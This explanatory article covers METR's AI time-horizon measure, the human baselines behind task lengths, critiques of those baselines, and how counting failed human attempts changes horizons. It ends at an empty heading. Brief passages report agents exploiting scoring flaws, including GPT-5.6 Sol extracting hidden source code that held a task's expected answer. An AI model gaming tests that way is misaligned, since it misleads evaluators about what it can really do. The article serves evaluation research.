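# Human performance baselines for AI time horizons and autonomy benchmarks

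## What is a time horizon, and what part do humans play in it?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and act over many steps. An autonomy evaluation tests what such an agent can finish without human help. The results are hard to express in a unit that is meaningful outside the test, since a score of 60% on a set of programming problems depends on who chose the problems. One widely used solution is to report the agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long people need to do them. Time horizons therefore rely on human baselines, which are measurements of people doing the same tasks as the agent.

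The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain why they wanted it. Models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than they did the last, so no single benchmark covers both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Some benchmark makers also pick questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. The time tasks take humans can serve as a single scale across all these models and tasks. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard anchoring ability to an outside scale as the central idea of METR's work, and cite the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading, as an earlier example.

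### From tasks to a fitted curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three sets: 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to thirty hours (HCAST), and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each (RE-Bench). One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor.

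A large amount of work does not always count as a long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Long tasks in METR's sense are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

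METR then determines each task's length, which is how long the task takes a skilled human. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For the rest, it mostly relies on expert estimates.

Then the agent attempts each task several times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program scores each run, and METR's staff then look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where needed. Every run counts as either a success or a failure, so tasks with graded scores need a pass mark, which also comes from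 the human testing. In HCAST, it is the score that the human participants were told to aim for, and in RE-Bench, it is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a success curve, a line that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the task length, based on how long people take. The fitting procedure estimates the other two quantities from the agent's successes and failures. These are h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. Log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h and log t cancel,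 and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of lengths matter, so going from ten minutes to twenty lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent attempts nine tasks at each of four lengths, six times each, which makes 54 attempts per length.

| Task length | Successes out of 54 | Success rate |
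|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 48 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 36 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 18 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 11% |

A curve with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 passes through all four points. For the one-hour tasks, log 120 − log 60 is 0.69, and σ(0.69) is 0.67, which matches the table. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, although the suite contains no two-hour task.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is log 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With a slope of β = 1, that is 120/4, or 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, the divisor is 16 and the 80% horizon is seven and a half minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how reliable they are. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.8 to 1 in this formula.

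Buyers of AI systems would presumably want a 99% horizon. METR does not publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate substantially.

### Common misreadings

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a person takes to do a task, not how long the agent works. An agent left running overnight may still have a horizon of minutes. METR reports that on the tasks agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps and often write in one go what a programmer would build up piece by piece.

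An agent can finish tasks longer than its time horizon, so the horizon is not the longest task it has managed. The invented agent above finished 16-hour tasks six times, but its horizon is two hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, introduces them as the longest tasks agents have managed, though the method it then describes is the fitted curve.

An eight-hour time horizon is not evidence that an agent can take over a professional's working day, let alone a given share of all jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Task length is based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, not an employee who knows it well. The tasks also come with full instructions and a result that a program can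 check, while most jobs involve other people and outcomes that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features, which they call "messiness", and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

An agent can still fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, and assuming otherwise is the misreading most likely to cause trouble in practice. The invented agent fails one in nine of its attempts at 15-minute tasks. Real failures are also less evenly spread than a smooth curve suggests. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The "50%" is therefore an average across tasks with very different success rates, not the chance of success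 on each one. Running the agent again is worthwhile on some tasks and useless on many others, and a user can't tell which from the length of the task.

Human time predicts a task's difficulty for an agent only on average, and Nguyen and Fithian found that even this average relationship is uneven. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, letting difficulty follow any rising curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result undermines the assumption that every doubling is an equal gain in ability.

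### Yardstick and comparator

So far, people have served as a yardstick. Their times label the tasks, and their scores set the pass mark. People can also serve as comparators, attempting the same task as the agent so that evaluators can compare their failures and errors with the agent's. The standard time horizon uses people only as a yardstick. METR computes t from successful attempts, so the average excludes attempts where someone gives up or submits a wrong answer.

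The invented agent succeeds at 16-hour tasks 11% of the time. Suppose nine people tried each of those tasks, and eight gave up while the ninth finished in 16 hours. The agent would then succeed about as often as the people did. If all nine had finished in 16 hours, the agent would do far worse than they did. But if METR accepts the time in both cases, the task length is the same and so is the agent's horizon, two hours.

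A measure that compared agents directly with people would separate the two cases. One candidate is a human-relative horizon, the task length at which the success curves of an agent and of humans cross. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for such a measure, saying that a fixed target of 50% or 80% does not reflect how reliable people are as tasks grow longer. METR has put little weight on its own human success rates because the people it paid had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. The standard figure does not measure human reliability, so it cannot show that an agent with a two-hour horizon is half as reliable as a person on two-hour tasks.

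### Where measurement stands

To find a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was 110 minutes. The doubling time, or how long the best models' horizon takes to double, was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this trend more than any one model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

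METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1), published in January 2026, enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of these long tasks have estimated times. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. The evaluation software also affects the result, since o3's horizon on the old tasks was 94 minutes with METR's former system and 78 with the new one. A quoted horizon is incomplete unless the task suite is named. For instance, GPT-5's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes comes from the older suite.

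TH1.1 soon became too easy. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where she works, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because a model that succeeds at nearly every task has too few failures to locate the 50% point precisely. Choices in the analysis also begin to affect the estimates more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing a single statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

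Cheating by models, as well as the shortage of long tasks, complicated measurement. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts at cheating. METR detected these more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly.

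*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added a set of much longer tasks, called TH2 here. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. TH1.1 had already given doubling times of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those since 2024, so the new figure confirms a fast pace more than it shows a further acceleration. The Information also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent leading models can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, which is well past the point at which TH1.1 stopped being reliable. Individual horizons still deserve less confidence than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon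 trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but individual horizons by considerably more.

The update also covers work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also compared models with people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

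## Who are the humans, and how are their times measured?

Most of the human times behind METR's time horizons come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an essay that rejects METR's method, cites the HCAST paper's figures of 140 people and 563 baseline attempts, or about four each. Kwa and colleagues used the attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks and added attempts from two other task sets, bringing the total to more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. The single-step tasks account for 249 of the attempts but almost none of the hours, so attempts at the longer tasks averaged about four and a half hours.

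### The baseliners

The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Witkin, METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR tries to give people tasks in their own field, but some baseliners worked on tasks only loosely related to what they knew. METR used its own employees for the single-step tasks.

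It's hard to say whether these people are faster or slower than a typical worker. They are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. But they start with much less context about the project than an employee who has worked on it for months, which lengthens the times. Kwa and colleagues describe both effects but do not estimate which is larger.

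### The task and the workspace

An HCAST task consists of instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the files are usually code, data or documentation. Every task requires only typing commands and editing text, because AI models are better with text than with images or a mouse. HCAST's makers aimed for realistic tasks that someone with a few years' experience in the field could finish, whereas many benchmark makers try to write the hardest questions they can.

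The 97 tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so Kwa and colleagues give each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of four tasks therefore counts twice as much as a family with only one task, instead of four times as much.

Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agent, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR records their screens and voices so that reviewers can check for cheating, and it discards attempts made with forbidden AI tools. RE-Bench baseliners, however, could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark for agents.

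The measured time includes more than the work itself. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a "ten-minute" task may contain as little as two and a half minutes of real work. This overhead may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed, such as how to forward a network port.

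That overhead would make up most of the measured time for a task that takes two seconds. For the single-step tasks, METR built a separate web page that starts the clock after the general instructions and stops it when the person answers.

Small changes to a task can greatly affect how long it takes people. In one HCAST task, a person has to find a fact in a collection of documents, and the instructions name the report that contains it. Kwa and colleagues made a second version in which the files and folders had meaningless names and the instructions did not name the report. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report was called the "ARA report", and guessed. This is only one task, but it shows that a change can make a task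 harder for people and easier for an AI, contrary to the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

### Pay and time limits

Witkin reports that baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

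Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is four hours. The success bonus is then $160 and the speed bonus is $320. Someone who succeeds in three hours and is the fastest earns $240 for the time and $480 in bonuses, for a total of $720. Someone who succeeds in five hours earns $400 for the time and the success bonus, for a total of $560. Someone who succeeds in three hours but comes second earns $240 for the time and the success bonus, for a total of $400.

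METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and in practice most attempts ended by then. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a commentary by someone who wrote a task for METR, illustrates the effect of this limit with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and the other anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If only attempts shorter than eight hours can succeed, the successful times for both tasks range from one to eight hours. Both tasks therefore get a length of about four hours, even though far fewer attempts at the second succeed.

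In RE-Bench, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length of these tasks at eight hours instead of measuring how long people needed.

### From attempts to a task length

METR takes the geometric mean of the times from HCAST attempts that reached the target score, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is 3 hours and 40 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people tend to take several times longer on a task than the rest, and because it predicts AI success better. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

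Each task length depends on only a few people. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts. In their main text, these are out of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, but in their appendix they are out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. Witkin divides 286 by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three successes per task. Since 21 of those tasks have no measured time, the others average between three and four. Some tasks must have fewer, because people succeed more often on easy tasks than on hard ones.

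Attempts are spread more evenly across the single-step tasks, with three or four at each. METR wrote 71 of these tasks and dropped five that more than one baseliner got wrong.

### Tasks without a measured time

METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful baseline attempt. At least one person had completed every task, so METR knew the tasks were possible. But many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, and METR did not count their attempts as baselines. The researchers based their estimates on the times from these attempts, which served as quality checks, and on the measured lengths of similar tasks.

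Estimated human times are most common among long tasks, which now matter most for measuring the best agents. METR measured human times for only 5 of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more (16%), compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite (43%). Few HCAST attempts lasted longer than eight hours, so some of the five may be RE-Bench tasks, whose eight hours is a time limit. METR also changed the human times of 26 existing tasks when it updated the suite, which shows that some of the numbers were provisional. These gaps mattered less when the best agents had horizons of an hour or two. Cotra gives the guessed lengths of long tasks as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

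*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR estimated the length of the contributor's task. No baseliner had finished it, so METR relied mainly on the number of hours a tester reported. The contributor had to recruit and manage this tester, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor trusts the tester's report but worries that others in the same position could exaggerate. The estimates also look odd, because METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

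Errors of this kind barely affected the original trend. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the projected date at which AI could do month-long tasks hardly changed. One likely reason is that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that every model failed them. The fitted curve is about the same whether a task that every model fails is listed as taking 10 hours or 18. The estimated lengths start to affect agents' horizons once agents succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others, as they did by 2026.

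Measuring long tasks is expensive. A co-author of the original study told the contributor that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baseline attempts, and that it would probably move to another way of arguing that models are safe before it had baselines for every task. Filling the gap in TH1.1 would require baselines for 26 more long tasks. If each needed three successful 16-hour attempts at $75 an hour, they would cost about $94,000 before bonuses and failed attempts. Failed attempts could easily multiply that figure, because METR pays for the hours either way. For the much longer tasks of TH2, one 40-hour attempt at $100 an hour would cost $4,000, and METR would have to find experts who can spare a whole week.

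### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues tested how much the baseliners' lack of context affects their speed, using METR's own software. They took five recent issues, which are requests to fix or change something in the code, and split one in two. The METR staff who maintain this code (the maintainers) had already done the work as part of their jobs. Outside contractors from the baseliner pool then tried the same issues, and maintainers scored the contractors' solutions as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant the code was ready to use, 0.75 that it was usable with minor flaws, 0.25 that it needed changes first, and 0 that it needed a fundamental rewrite.

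There are contractor times for only four pieces of work:

| Piece of work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| Change a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Half of a two-part issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
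| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

In Kwa and colleagues' summary, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. The low end comes from work that wasn't ready to use, so the contractor would have needed more time to finish it. The other three ratios are between 14 and 19, all from jobs that took a maintainer five minutes.

If the 5-to-18 range applied to longer work, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take someone with full context 27 to 96 minutes. For an employer comparing the agent with its own experienced staff, the horizon would be much shorter than eight hours.

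The gap may be better described as a difference in minutes than as a ratio, though. The differences, in the last column of the table, vary much less than the ratios. The contractor needed roughly 60 to 90 minutes more whether the job took a maintainer 5 minutes or 20. That would make sense if most of the extra time went on setting up and learning how the code works, which a newcomer has to do once however small the job is. If the extra time stayed the same on longer work, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about six and a half to seven hours, and the discount would be small.

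A second check by Kwa and colleagues gives this reading some support. SWE-bench Verified is a set of coding issues from public software projects, with human estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners, who were new to the code, tried four issues with estimates under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. They also tried two with estimates of one to four hours, and both took between two and three hours. They were much slower than estimated on most of the short issues but not on the long ones.

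One check covered four issues and the other six, so neither reading is secure, and the truth may lie between them. Longer tasks usually touch more of a codebase than a five-minute fix does, so a newcomer probably has more to learn. Dividing every time horizon by 18 would still be a mistake, because METR's suite consists of tasks that need little context, and the gap on them should be smaller than on METR's own code.

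The comparison also included AI models, whose results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Writing comments in ten files was one of the quickest tasks for a maintainer, at five minutes, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did not complete it once in about 30 runs. The models should usually have managed a five-minute task, but their failure is unsurprising if the task is rated at the hour and a half it took a contractor.

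The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools or statistical methods that the code used. The models knew these but struggled to take account of the wider codebase. So although contractor time was a fair guide to whether these models would succeed, it didn't show why they failed. The models were from 2024, and contractor time may not have remained a fair guide as models improved.

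This suggests that anyone deciding what to give an agent should ask how long the job would take a capable freelancer who has never seen the project. METR recommends interpreting its task lengths in much the same way.

### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

Witkin argues that METR's data on human times is so poor that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. METR had not commented on the essay when it came out, but its researchers have addressed most of the same points elsewhere.

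He objects that METR describes its task lengths as times for "humans" when they come from about three people per task, recruited through one social network. Such a group cannot represent all software engineers, let alone everyone. METR does not claim that it does. It describes the baseliners as skilled professionals, and Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon always depends on the skill and context of the people who set the times. They repeated the analysis using only the baseliners they trusted most, only the best time on each task, and only the worst, and found their results largely unchanged.

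This answers part of the objection. The baseliners do not have to represent the whole population, as long as METR applies the same baseline to every model. But the time assigned to each task depends on who the baseliners were, and rerunning the analysis with the same pool cannot show how a different pool would have performed. Witkin is right that a headline about tasks that take "humans" five hours goes beyond the data.

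He also objects to hourly pay, since slower baseliners earn more. Because only one person per task gets the speed bonus, he argues that the average baseliner earned more by taking longer. In the example above, an extra hour earns $80 and the speed bonus is $320. Slowing down by an hour therefore raises a baseliner's expected earnings if it reduces their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. Someone who doesn't expect to be fastest has no reason to hurry.

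Witkin's argument is weaker if baseliners could move on to other tasks, as Kwa and colleagues indicate they could. An hour of deliberate delay earns $80, while starting a new task and finishing it in the average time earns $120 an hour because of the success bonus. Kwa and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, because they think the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR also asked people to work as fast as they could and recorded their screens. Witkin has identified a real weakness in the design, but he has no evidence that people did slow down. Timing similar people under a different pay scheme would show how large the effect is.

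His evidence that the times are too long for an expert is much stronger, and most of it comes from METR. He cites the time baseliners spent reading instructions and refreshing their memories, and the contractors' slow work on METR's own code. He argues that if a task takes a baseliner five hours and a specialist one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how well an AI could replace the specialist. METR agrees that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and attributes this to the lack of context. They disagree mainly about whether a measure that needs this much explanation should be presented as the length of tasks that AI can do.

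On realism, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, including automatic scoring and the absence of other people. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. He thinks METR should have made its headline result the success rate on the "messier" half of the tasks, where no model in the original study reached 30%. Kwa and colleagues answer that progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

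That is a good answer about the pace of progress but not about the level of ability. The comparison also covers only a narrow range of messiness. On METR's 16-point scale, the average task scores 3.2 and none scores above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend on METR's messier tasks is therefore weak evidence about work as messy as writing a research paper.

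Witkin adds that about a third of HCAST's tasks have solutions online, so models may have seen the answers in training. This would raise the models' success rates without changing the human times. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors reports repeating the analysis with only the single-step tasks and the HCAST tasks that METR believes to be private. The doubling time was roughly eight months instead of seven, but with much wider error bars, because only 32 of the 170 tasks were private HCAST tasks. Leaked answers therefore do not seem to explain the trend, though the check is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

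Many of METR's defenders answer the whole critique by saying that if every human time is too long by the same factor, the estimated rate of AI progress is unaffected. Witkin responds that the errors are probably uneven. He reasons that experts have little room to go faster on short tasks but might finish long ones much faster. Correcting the times would then narrow the gap between short and long tasks, and AI progress would look slower.

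The few available measurements suggest the opposite. In both of METR's checks, people without context lost proportionally more time on short tasks than on long ones. Using expert times would therefore reduce the times for short tasks most, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. The trend on SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume an engineer who knows the code, is consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that underestimated times for the easy issues may partly explain the faster trend. However, the two sets contain different tasks, so the human times may not explain the whole difference.

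ErnestScribbler found the doubling time otherwise robust, but points to one possible bias that cannot be tested with the available data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the measured times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Another METR researcher, replying to the task contributor, ranked the study's claims from most to least deserving of confidence: the exponential trend on METR's tasks, the exact doubling time, the horizons themselves, and the extent to which any of this applies to real software work. Witkin's best-supported objections concern the last two, where METR was already least confident.

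## How often do humans fail the same tasks, and what changes when their failures count?

METR bases its task lengths on successful human attempts, but many attempts failed. The totals in Kwa et al. imply that 49% failed on HCAST and RE-Bench combined, but only 38% on HCAST alone. RE-Bench attempts had no target score, so the higher figure may count around a hundred of them as failures. The 38% may also be slightly too high, because the HCAST total seems to include some attempts that METR discarded for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Roughly a third of HCAST attempts failed, or perhaps slightly more.

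On the single-step tasks, people failed 13 of 249 attempts, or 5%. The task design kept this rate low, because METR had dropped tasks that more than one person got wrong, and on fill-in-the-blank tasks people could keep trying until they found the answer or chose to skip.

### Success by task length

METR also fitted a success curve to its baseliners, using the same formula as for AI agents. The essay that argues for a human-relative horizon gives the parameters of this fit. In the notation used earlier, they are a 50% point of h = 98 minutes and a slope of β = 0.56, which give these success rates:

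| Task length | Fitted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 74% |
| 1 hour | 57% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 16 hours | 22% |

These figures are points on a smooth curve, not counts of attempts. The 16-hour figure is mostly extrapolation, since METR paid for only eight hours per task. But Kwa and colleagues report that people often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks, which confirms the general pattern.

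The eight-hour limit can't explain most of the failures on shorter tasks. According to the curve, 43% of attempts at one-hour tasks failed, although people had up to eight hours for each.

### Why people failed

Kwa and colleagues describe several causes of failure but do not report how many failures each one explains. Some people lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored. Some submitted a quick guess, since the pay scheme rewarded moving on to easier work. Submitting too early is one of the few single mistakes that can ruin an HCAST attempt. On the longest tasks, some people presumably ran out of paid time.

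Only some of these causes have to do with the task itself. Someone stopping because a delivery arrives doesn't make the task harder for an AI agent, but a plausible wrong answer may mean the task contains a trap that would catch an agent too.

Giving up early is harder to classify, because agents also do it. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 of them the model abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it. METR counts such a run against the agent, but leaves the attempt out when a person does the same.

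### Why leaving out failures shortens the task

People who would need a long time for a task are more likely to run out of paid hours or lose patience, so successful attempts come disproportionately from fast workers and their average time is too short. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where failures are most common. They say it may lead them to underestimate both the ability of AI models and how fast it is improving.

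METR gives two reasons for leaving out failed human attempts. First, estimating how the chance of success on each task grows with the time spent would take far more attempts than METR could afford. Second, many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI models. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) repeats the second reason and says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

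Failures also affect task lengths because METR uses an expert's estimate when too few people succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of TH1.1 tasks have such an estimate because METR either could not obtain human times or judged them invalid.

### A worked example

Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in four, and the third stops after eight without finishing. METR would use only the two successes, whose geometric mean is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours.

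The unfinished attempt still contains information, but it is censored, meaning it shows only that the person needed more than the eight hours they spent. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have developed methods, known as survival analysis, to include those patients.

The simplest of these methods is an exponential model. It treats a person who has not yet finished as equally likely to finish in the next minute, however long they have already worked. If the mean time is m hours, the probability density for finishing at time t is (1/m)e^(−t/m), and the chance of still being unfinished after eight hours is e^(−8/m). Multiplying the terms for the three people gives the likelihood of the data:

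L(m) = (1/m)e^(−2/m) × (1/m)e^(−4/m) × e^(−8/m) = m^(−2) e^(−14/m)

This is largest when m = 7, so the estimated mean is seven hours. Dividing everyone's combined working time of 14 hours by the two successes gives the same result.

Comparing 2.8 hours with 7 overstates the effect of counting the failure, because 2.8 is a geometric mean and 7 is an ordinary mean. In the exponential model, half of all people would finish within 4.9 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that human times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Fitting that distribution to the same three attempts gives a geometric mean of about 4.7 hours, so counting the failure raises the geometric mean by about two thirds.

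Both calculations assume that the third person would have finished eventually, and that they stopped for a reason unrelated to how much work remained. The second assumption is fairly reasonable if their paid hours ran out, but not if they stopped because they were stuck, in which case they probably needed much longer than the model estimates. If they lacked the necessary expertise, they might never have finished, so there may be no finishing time to estimate.

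Attempts abandoned early change the estimate less, because a censored attempt counts only for the time someone spent on it. If the third person had got bored and left after ten minutes, the exponential mean would be 3.1 hours, barely above the 3 hours that the two successes give on their own. This weakens METR's argument that failures should be left out because many have irrelevant causes. METR's practical reason for leaving them out is stronger, since with three or four attempts per task, a single long failure can dominate the result.

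### What happens to AI horizons

ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons rise because the tasks the agents succeeded at now count as longer, while the agents' successes and failures stay the same. Applying this correction to GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1 would raise it to between 4.6 and 5.2 hours.

The correction affects the trend much less, and would not change it at all if it lengthened every task by the same factor. Humans fail long tasks more often, so the correction should lengthen those tasks more and make progress look faster, as Kwa and colleagues suspected. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so any such effect in METR's data is small. The result is weaker evidence about the longest tasks, because most of them have estimated lengths and few or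 no valid human attempts to reconsider.

This correction still uses people only as a measure. An agent must still succeed 50% of the time, no matter how many people fail.

### A time horizon for people

A time horizon can be calculated for people as it is for AI agents, by finding the task length at which they succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues explain that one might expect a person with x hours available to finish about half of the tasks that typically take x hours, which would make their horizon about x hours. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, which suggests a human horizon of around eight hours, but the measured horizon was only about an hour and a half.

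Taken literally, this means that AI overtook skilled professionals in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on the same task suite, compared with 98 for people, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon was also longer than people's, at about 26 minutes compared with about eight.

The human figure implies that skilled professionals fail one in five tasks that take about eight minutes, which METR does not believe. People who had to finish such tasks at work would surely do better, if only because they would try again after a mistake. Kwa and colleagues call the human horizon artificially low and attribute this to the pay scheme.

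That explanation is plausible, but METR has not tested it by paying people to persist. Some failures came from a lack of expertise, which better pay would not fix. The figure for well-motivated baseliners is probably higher than an hour and a half, but METR's data don't show how much higher.

### Where the human and AI curves cross

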